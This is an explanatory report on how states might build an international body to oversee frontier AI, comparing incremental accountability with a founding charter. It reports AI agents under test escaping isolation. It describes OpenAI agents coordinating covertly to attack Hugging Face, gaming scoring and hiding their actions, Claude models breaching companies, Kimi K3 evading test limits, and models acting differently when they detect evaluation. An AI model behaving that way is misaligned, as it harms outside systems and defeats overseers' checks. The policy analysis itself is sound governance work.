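# Step-by-step accountability or a founding charter first: how to build an international body for frontier AI

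## What is the choice, and what oversight of frontier AI exists now?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 28 governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed on a similar definition, which Computer Weekly reported as any highly capable general-purpose model that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Systems at the frontier in 2023 are now far behind it, which is a problem for any treaty that names a fixed level of ability.

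No standing international organisation has authority over frontier AI systems. Companies police themselves, some governments have passed laws, and a few public institutes test models. Since September 2026 a group of political leaders has asked the member states of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution to oversee frontier AI. States could begin such a body in two ways. Under the step-by-step approach, they start with limited accountability mechanisms that rest on national oversight, and add powers later. Under the charter-first approach, they agree on a founding treaty before the body begins work. This charter serves as the body's constitution and sets out its powers, organs, voting and enforcement.

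Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A company that publishes a safety report has explained its conduct, but it is not yet accountable in this sense if nobody can reject the report or if rejection has no consequences for the company.

Verification is how one state checks that another state, or a company in it, keeps its commitments. It differs from testing. When the UK's AI Security Institute tests an American model, British officials learn something about what the model can do. Kenya's government can use that test to check whether the American company has kept a promise only if it can see the result and has reason to trust it.

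The best argument for going step by step is that nobody yet knows which tests reliably predict dangerous behaviour, which levels of ability deserve a response, or how an inspector could check a training run without taking trade secrets. A treaty written now may fix wrong answers that take years to amend. National authorities already have legal power over the companies in their territory, so states should begin with duties that are useful straight away, such as reporting serious incidents, admitting independent evaluators and explaining decisions to other governments. Each duty produces information needed for the next step, and each is light enough that a reluctant government might accept it. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued along these lines in October 2026 when he suggested a pilot scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents. *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*, in The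 Independent Singapore, quotes him as saying that a pilot would help countries "learn what works and build confidence before moving towards a wider framework".

Defenders of a charter can reply that the first arrangement decides who has power over all the later ones. A state without frontier companies has its best bargaining position before the body exists, while other states still want its signature. Once the body is running, the governments and companies that benefited from the early rules will defend them, resulting in lock-in, where the rules are too costly or too well defended to change. A body that depends on voluntary cooperation also has to keep the goodwill of the companies it monitors. It will handle dangerous material, such as details of security holes, perhaps before anyone has agreed who may see it or who can overrule the director. And if AI abilities rise quickly, states may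 need strong powers well before the third or fourth step. On this view, the slow, quarrelsome negotiation over a charter is valuable because everyone can still walk away while it is under way.

### Powers on the first day, and rules written by the first day

These two cases are partly about different things, because "start small" can mean either that the body has few powers on its first day or that states have written little of its constitution by then. The two often go together, but there are real organisations with each of the four combinations.

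| | Strong powers or real pressure | Few powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Full founding charter** | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | World AI Cooperation Organization |
| **No founding treaty** | Financial Action Task Force | International network of national AI institutes |

The chemical weapons organisation sends inspectors into member states under a detailed treaty. The World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, has a charter but little authority. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has no founding treaty, yet governments change their laws to stay off its lists. It gained much of that influence after its founding, so its place in the table reflects its position today. The network of institutes has neither a treaty nor a means of putting pressure on governments.

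Whether an international body has a founding treaty is therefore a separate question from how much power it has. A government could consistently want a full constitution for an organisation that at first only collects incident reports, or strong pressure on companies next year with no treaty. Much of the dispute over how to begin would be clearer if each side answered both questions separately.

### What present oversight can compel

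The innermost layer is the companies' own safety frameworks. Each framework describes the dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards the developer will apply if it does. The company writes the framework, judges its own compliance and can revise the text. The framework alone gives outsiders no power to compel anything. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that companies should also admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-level access. According to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, they would check that a company follows its safety practices and would report misbehaviour by its AI systems. Outsiders would see much more, but this access alone would not let them stop anything, and a company that grants it voluntarily can withdraw it.

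Binding law goes further, and the European Commission has the broadest powers. Since August 2026 it can enforce the EU AI Act's (Regulation 2024/1689) duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models directly or through experts it appoints, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act applies only to models that a company places on the European market, and how far it covers a model still in internal testing is debatable.

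In the United States, the binding rules come from individual states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which was previously voluntary, and to follow it. The state's attorney general can sue over violations, with penalties of up to one million dollars each. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The list of such incidents is fairly narrow. It includes loss of control over a model only if this causes death or bodily injury, though it can include a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer even when no one is hurt. Other governments learn little from these reports because the Office regularly publishes only an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, first due in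 2027.

Illinois and New York have both legislated on frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026) and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, September 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*), but it is not legally binding. An auditor who finds a failing can tell the company's board, but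 the accord gives no court or agency the authority to act on the finding. The accord may still matter for an international body, since six of the most important companies have now publicly accepted that an outsider should check their controls. A later treaty could require the same check and set consequences for failures.

National AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems, and they supply much of the technical competence that any of these arrangements would need. Their international network goes back to the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*). The statement, published by the UK government as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), uses verbs such as "commend", "recognise" and "affirm".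 According to a UK government press release, the practical plan was to share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and to monitor "AI harms and safety incidents".

The network cannot compel a company to hand over a model or a member to share its findings. What an institute can do depends on its own national law and on what companies agree to. The EU is the exception, because the Commission's AI Office can rely on the AI Act. Newer links between governments also depend on voluntary cooperation. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* records that British and Norwegian ministers met on 12 November 2026 and committed to "explore collaboration" on subjects including the testing and evaluation of AI.

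The outermost layer of oversight is the United Nations, where the General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other participants. Neither can compel anyone to act, and the Panel has no right to company data, so it relies on what others choose to share. When the Panel published a brief on the loss of human control in September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged outside experts, including those at frontier companies, to engage with its work, as the Emirates news agency WAM reported in *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

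On 23 September 2026 the Security Council, the only UN organ that can bind states against their will, held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France argued that the issue falls within the Council's remit because AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an account of that week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. But the meeting was a briefing, and the United States and China, where most frontier companies are, each hold a veto.

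The EU and a few American states therefore hold the compulsory powers in this system. Nothing in it requires a frontier company, or the government of the country where it trains its models, to warn every foreign government that may have been affected by one of the company's systems, a gap that was easy to overlook until the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and published its findings in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200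 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. CNA adds that they tried to hide what they had done.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, four days later, that its agents were the likely attackers.

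There were other cases. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its Claude models had breached the systems of three companies during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics, as the Center on International Cooperation notes.

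The Australian disclosure shows the international problem most clearly. Australia does not host OpenAI's training runs and cannot inspect them, yet an OpenAI agent reached its public records. The Hugging Face attack also exposed a weakness in the most popular remedy. Under most proposals, companies would test models before releasing them, but this harm came from a test, so rules that begin at release would have missed it. To catch the next case, an international body would need to know what happens inside companies during training and evaluation, which is far more intrusive than requiring a certificate at release.

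### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), at UN headquarters on 21 September 2026. It refers to AI systems that have recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, but does not name Hugging Face. The incident was one of several causes. Støre said he was responding to warnings from AI companies' own representatives, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

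The leaders make three demands, each of a different group. They say companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should "build on existing international mechanisms" and "explore" founding a new institution that could write standards, "enable verification" and call governments together once AI systems cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a defined level of AI ability that triggers agreed duties or meetings.

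Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. The Independent Singapore reported that nine more countries joined soon afterwards. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. According to ChannelNews in *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), the British prime minister prefers to develop safety standards through the G20, which the UK chairs in 2027, and France may have wanted a text of its own.

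The third demand is compatible with both ways of starting an international body. "Build on existing international mechanisms" suits an approach of small steps, and "explore" commits nobody to a result. But an institution that sets standards needs a rule for adopting them, and one that convenes states when a system crosses a threshold needs someone with the authority to define the threshold and declare that it has been crossed, which are matters for a charter. "Enable verification" could mean an inspectorate with its own staff or a secretariat that circulates test methods to national institutes. Hindustan Times pointed out that the signatories fix no thresholds, establish no agency and create no binding testing regime.

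People have therefore read the same sentence as describing different institutions. Støre compared the proposal to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has a founding statute and inspectors. Stubb, in the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), spoke of international bodies, in the plural, that would set standards and monitor their verification. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, a report on the Swiss financial site cash.ch, went well beyond the text and said the new institution would set binding standards and carry out checks itself. The sentence's vagueness probably helped to collect signatures, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of support for either approach.

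Since then, governments have leaned towards small steps. Støre and Stubb held an online meeting on 28 October with leaders from 31 countries. Experts from interested states will now discuss possible international mechanisms, according to the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, and Wong's reporting pilot came out of the same meeting. On 9 November France launched a separate declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its first signatories included Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, as well as ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, and that Google and Meta had not signed. The signatories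 plan a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers can compare models from different companies.

None of this is binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the declaration's contents, but that such promises have failed before when no regulator followed them up.

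Some critics reject the choice itself. Matthias Spielkamp, who directs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, told the press that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thinks the EU and the American government could hold leading developers to account today by enforcing European law and existing statutes against computer intrusion, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. This is a stronger objection to the charter-first approach, since the step-by-step approach needs stronger national enforcement anyway. Relying on EU and American enforcement would do less for a country like Australia, whose government would have to wait for authorities in Washington or Brussels to act on its behalf.

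## How would a body built step by step on national oversight work?

An international body of this kind would rarely deal with companies directly. National authorities would question the companies, test their models and punish violations. The international body would collect what those authorities learn, compare their methods and, much later, judge whether a state's oversight is good enough for other states to rely on.

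In September 2024, before the current appeals, a group of scientists proposed that each country set up an authority to respond to AI incidents within its borders. These authorities would cooperate, and a new international body would follow in the long term (Fortune, 2024). In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both worked on the UN's earlier advisory body on AI, argue that nobody needs to wait for a universal treaty. They want a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and companies to start from the existing network of national institutes.

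No single proposal covers the whole route from such a coalition to a body with real power, but together the existing proposals form five steps, with states giving up a little more control at each.

| Step | What information moves | Who decides | Legal basis | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reporting | Accounts of serious incidents | National authorities, which choose what to pass on | National reporting duties and permission to share abroad | Publicity, perhaps a national fine |
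| Common tests and mutual recognition | Test methods and results | National institutes | Memoranda, or a statute where results have legal effect | Other institutes stop accepting the results |
| Peer review of regulators | A regulator's powers, staffing and case files | Officials from other regulators | Consent of the state under review | Published criticism and a return visit |
| Jurisdictional certification | Review findings, set against a common standard | The international body | An agreement on standards, voting and appeals | Refusal or suspension of the certificate |
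| Market consequences | Lists of certified states, trade and chip records | Each importing or exporting state | National trade law, probably with a treaty behind it | Loss of chips or customers |

Suppose a company in California is testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased model. Someone has left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake, and the model publishes a malicious software package that ends up on computers at a port in Kenya and a hospital in Norway. In a very similar case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, during one of Anthropic's tests, and the package reached 15 systems, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into learned of it from Anthropic. The Kenyan port would probably also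 depend on the company to tell it.

### Reporting incidents across borders

The UN's scientific panel has noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). For example, it emerged in summer 2026 that several companies had been making much the same mistake in their test set-ups without knowing about each other. Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts, and found its break-ins, only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Meta confirmed another break-in, with a similar cause, in August.

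The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, already runs a public AI incident monitor, but it draws on news articles, so it can include only what journalists have reported. One entry, *Tech Giants Warn of Surge in AI-Driven Cyberattacks, Urge Global Cyber Defense* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of press coverage of an open letter.

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee advanced AI, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations. Organisations that build or test models capable of cyberattacks should cut those models off from the internet by default (air gapping). Governments and experts should establish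 an international body to standardise safer ways of giving such models outside access and to keep a record of containment failures. These failures "must be reported to the body and eventually made public". Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) points out that the letter gives the body no legal authority over any company. Under the step-by-step approach, national legislatures would have to make reporting and publication mandatory.

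National reporting rules still have gaps. Under California's narrow list of reportable incidents, the company with the stray software package might not have to report to the state. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. But the United States has no federal law that specifically regulates such models, according to UA.News' *Experts urge isolating cyber-capable AI models from internet*. Participating states would need a common definition of a serious incident, and their authorities would need permission to send details abroad within days.

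If all this were in place, officials in Kenya and Norway would learn the package's name and the date it appeared. They could search their networks for it, warn other ports and hospitals, and question the Americans, but they could not make the company answer. This would still be a large improvement for fairly little money, and it would require no agreement about how to regulate AI. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the letter, compares it to the study of air accidents and says countries can share reports without adopting one regulatory system.

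Some sceptics think the scientists exaggerate the need for international oversight. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Even if that is true for Europe, the Act does nothing for Kenya. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, a report on the site Lowyat.NET, quotes their description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". If anything, LeCun's point supports a registry, since engineers can fix an engineering failure once they hear about it. For example, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the limits of a test environment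 based on the British institute's testing framework, which others using that framework would want to know.

### Seeing inside the company

A company can report an incident only once it has recognised it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. Even the strictest reporting duty would probably have produced nothing in those two months.

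In June 2026, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, The Decoder reported. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy framework from his company, Anthropic, adds that each developer should have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI.

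Amodei cites bank supervision as his model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that his plan omits what makes bank supervisors effective. A bank cannot stop its supervisor's pay after a disagreement. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and both sides know the sequence in advance. As a last resort, the supervisor can take steps such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend. They consider someone with only a desk in the building and a right to publish to be an auditor rather than a supervisor.

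Their own proposal has three steps: publication, contract and law. For now, they ask only for publication. A company would state publicly who has the power to stop a training run or a release. It would assign a named person to every consequential decision. Before acting on a decision, it would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse it, and it would add the outcome later. If a manager overrode a warning and harm followed, the record would include the manager's name. The public would see a summary, and a supervisor, once there is one, would read the full record.

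For each generation of models, the company would also publish the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope the team set beforehand. Suppose building takes 150 days and reviewing takes 200, the company starts each new model as soon as the last is ready, and a single team does all the reviews. Model B is then ready 50 days before the team finishes reviewing model A, and model C is ready 100 days before it finishes reviewing model B. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog review debt. They set no safe ratio between building time and review time, because the length of a review does not determine its quality. Instead, each company would commit in advance to what it must finish before taking the next step.

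At the contract stage, an outside supervisor would gain the authority to stop training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power, releases of models above a set level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). The companies would pay into a common fund, so that none of them pays its own supervisor. The stops would take effect only after an agreed number of companies had signed, because a company that bound itself alone would fall behind its competitors. Even then, a company facing an expensive stop could leave the contract or move the work to another country, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think a law must eventually follow.

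The proposal's main strength is that publication is a small enough burden that a company might actually accept it. But nobody has tried the whole package, and three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The scheme would give an international body evidence. After the Californian incident, an American authority with a right to the full record could see who approved the test environment and whether a colleague had objected. The Kenyan government would see only the summary, which is still more than it would get today.

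The UN panel's September brief lists a related option called regulatory markets, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. AI companies would buy oversight from private supervisors, which governments would license and oversee. Private firms might recruit engineers faster than a ministry can, but AI companies would again be paying their own supervisors. Whether that matters depends on how readily a government would withdraw a lenient supervisor's licence. The panel also considered incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, which are familiar from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity.

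### Tests that other countries accept

The most detailed plan for getting from national institutes to an international organisation comes from Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes five phases that end in an International AI Agency:

1. National institutes test a new generation of frontier models.
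2. The institutes build secure channels for exchanging data and test some models together.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on risk thresholds and safeguards, perhaps with a permanent secretariat.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether companies and states comply.
5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

In Belfield's account, an international standard would emerge in practice once the institutes agreed on the best way to test for a particular danger and each government wrote that method into its own rules. Companies would benefit because they could provide access and information once instead of a dozen times in slightly different forms. The institutes could also specialise, with one studying biological risks and another the inner workings of models. Mutual recognition would go a step further, so that Norway, for example, would accept a British test result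 without repeating the test.

Governments have done better at testing models than at reaching agreements. In Seoul in 2024, they hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready before the next summit, in France, but two years later the Call for Control still set no thresholds. Ministers are also still suggesting new forums. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would assess models, according to Arab48.

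Governments that share a test result also share its errors. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. If 15 governments accept one British result, and the model behaved well only because it recognised the test, all 15 will be wrong about the model. A second institute should therefore repeat a sample of the tests with its own methods, even though this duplicates some work.

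In the Californian case, Norway's officials could find out which institute had examined the model and whether it had also examined the test environment. The institutes could add a check for this failure to their common methods. If an American test had wrongly passed the company's containment, other countries could refuse American results until the method improved. Those countries would still need the company's consent to run their own tests, except in the EU, where the Commission can evaluate models under the AI Act.

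### Regulators reviewing regulators

Good tests achieve little if the regulator that receives the results does not act on them. In a peer review, officials from several countries visit a national regulator, read its files and interview its staff. They check whether it can compel companies to hand over documents, employs engineers who understand them, and has ever used its strongest powers. Nuclear regulators already review one another this way through the International Atomic Energy Agency, when the country under review invites them. The reviewers make recommendations and can return later to see what has changed, but they cannot give orders.

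At this step, a government has to start justifying its actions. Incident reports and test results only let other governments see what happened, but a reviewer can ask the American authorities when they first heard of the malicious package, why Kenya heard on the day it did, and whether anyone checked the company's repairs afterwards.

American law would complicate the review, because foreign governments deal with Washington but the binding rules on frontier AI come from California and a few other states. Reviewers who examined only federal agencies would miss most of the law. To cover it, they would also have to examine state bodies such as California's Office of Emergency Services, whose officials do not conduct foreign policy.

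Peer review also tends to be lenient, because the reviewers will soon be reviewed themselves. This problem may be worse in AI than in other fields. Few governments employ anyone who has supervised a frontier company, so the same few people would keep reviewing one another.

### Certifying states instead of companies

Under jurisdictional certification, the international body would decide whether a state's system of AI oversight meets a common standard, whereas a peer review only gives advice. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed this in 2023 in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify states and leave each state to regulate its own companies. Belfield says this design most closely resembles the international organisations for civil aviation and shipping and the Financial Action Task Force.

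One advantage of certification is that the body would not need to hold a copy of any model or send inspectors into data centres, so companies would have less reason to fear for their trade secrets. It would mainly need experienced regulators and lawyers. States could also keep their own legal traditions. One might license developers in advance and another might rely on heavy liability for damage, and both could be certified if their results were good enough.

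But a certificate is indirect evidence. It would show Kenya that American regulators are competent, though even competent regulators can miss a badly isolated test. Belfield's agency would monitor companies and their computing clusters directly. It would start with an inexpensive step, comparing what companies publish with what they have promised and with what independent testers have found. It would then try remote monitoring, using cryptographic methods that do not reveal what a computation contains. Inspections would come last and cover only the largest data centres, where inspectors might check randomly chosen chips for tampering. Belfield sees the two designs as points on a spectrum. A body could certify states first and add inspections if its certificates proved unreliable.

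Under the step-by-step approach, certification also raises the questions that defenders of a charter want to settle at the outset. Someone has to write the standard, vote on each state and hear appeals. The Financial Action Task Force operates without a treaty, so a less formal agreement might be enough, but even that agreement has to specify whose vote counts. If the agreement gave it the authority, the body could respond to the Californian case by making the American certificate conditional on a federal duty to warn foreign victims promptly, but Washington could ignore the decision if losing the certificate had no consequences.

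### Making a lost certificate costly

Trager and colleagues suggested that certified states refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and restrict exports of specialised hardware to those states. Belfield concentrates on hardware. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that comply with the agency's safeguards. A country could not stay at the frontier by stockpiling chips, because they become outdated within a few years or even months. Only a few governments would have to take part, since the crucial suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

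Belfield concedes that export controls encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that need less computing power. He also accepts that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a system that divides the world into those who may build frontier AI and those who may not. He expects an agency of American allies without China to be more likely than one that includes it. His argument assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous amounts of computing power, and he acknowledges that the argument would be much weaker if this changed.

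Chip controls work against countries that have to buy their chips from others. This is a problem for the example, because most frontier companies are American and the United States controls much of the supply chain itself. Taiwan or the Netherlands could in theory withhold manufacturing or machinery, but it is hard to imagine either doing this to its most important ally over an infected computer in a Norwegian hospital.

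Import restrictions are more plausible against a powerful state. The EU can already restrict a model on its own market, and if a group of large markets barred products from uncertified states, that would matter to any company that wants to sell there. Kenya's market is too small for such a threat to work alone, so at the final step the port in Kenya would depend on the EU, or another large buyer, being willing to start a trade dispute on its behalf.

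### What if a national authority loses its access?

The main objection to this design is that it is only as strong as its national parts. Britain's AI Security Institute looks like one of the strongest, and it is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But the institute is part of a government department, and no statute entitles it to see a model before release, so it relies on the companies' consent. The American institute began in the same way in 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with it that were not legally binding, Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

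In late September 2026 the White House asked the largest American developers to stop giving the British institute their new models. Officials said that these were American companies and that the United States should check their systems first, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The Business Times calls this a request, while NDTV Profit describes a policy that required White House approval first. If it was only a request, the episode is more worrying, because the companies complied without being required to. They raised no objection, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports.

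If the higher steps had been in place, the damage would have spread to other countries. Under mutual recognition, countries that relied on British results would have lost their information about the newest American models when Britain did, though they had no dispute with Washington. Peer reviewers could have praised the institute's staff and methods in mid-September, and the institute could have been certified then, but by the end of the month it had no access to the newest models.

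The White House dropped its demand by 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But he also told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Supporters of the step-by-step approach can reply that a charter would not have helped. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a government that would not let a close ally test American models is unlikely to accept international inspectors with stronger rights. Chesterman and Hall conclude that the United States and China will be indispensable in the long run, but that work should not wait for them. Countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore could build the institution first. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a charter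 to make the United States cooperate, but it is less convincing if the United States has already signed. Withdrawing voluntary access breaks no rule, whereas a government that blocked inspectors under a treaty would be in open breach, and other members could respond.

Supporters can also say that Parliament could fix the British weakness by making testing by the institute a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. A company that received the same request from Washington would then have to weigh displeasing the American government against losing British customers. If several countries passed such laws, no single withdrawal of access would leave all of them unable to test frontier models. This is probably the best defence of the approach, and it means that a government wanting to start with modest international steps should first give its own institute legal powers.

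A law of this kind would still apply only to models that a company wants to sell in that country, not to an internal test like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. Other governments depend on American law to require that someone examine tests run in the United States, and on the US government to share the findings.

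## What would a full charter have to settle before the body starts?

A founding treaty could replace this dependence with a right to be warned. If the United States had promised in a charter to warn every country harmed by an AI system on American soil, Kenya could demand the warning. But to write even that one promise, negotiators have to decide which systems it covers, which states it binds, who judges whether a warning came in time, and what happens if it came late.

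No group of states has negotiated such a treaty for frontier AI, but researchers have drafted or outlined several. China has founded an AI organisation with a milder purpose.

### Three proposals and one signed agreement

The philosopher William MacAskill attached a plain-English draft treaty to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He wants a group of democracies, led by the United States, to jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Members would forbid the largest training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. MacAskill says that the specifics are almost certainly wrong and that he does not plan to pursue the idea further, but he gives vote shares and limits, which most proposals lack. The project would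 build AI as well as police it, so it goes well beyond the Call for Control. A body that only oversaw AI would also need the treaty's clauses on thresholds, voting and penalties.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, published a stricter draft in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training above a set size, track AI chips, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI applications.

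*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty". Under the treaty, developers could train models above a certain size only under strict oversight. An international network of national AI institutes would oversee audits of the models and of each developer's information security and governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

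China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) reports that on 16 July 2026, in Shanghai, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its seat in the city. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania.

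China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, and Beijing Daily published the text of the decision. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. He said the organisation focuses on practical cooperation and building skills in the Global South.

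RCC is a regional communications body to which several of the signatories belong. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source software. None of these accounts mentions a power to license, inspect or fine an AI company. The Chinese ministry's announcement of the signing also doesn't describe the organisation's organs or voting rule, both of which a government would need to know when deciding whether to join.

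The table uses the standard measure of training size, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations, a computer performs while training a model.

| | Forethought | MIRI | Scholefield and colleagues | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
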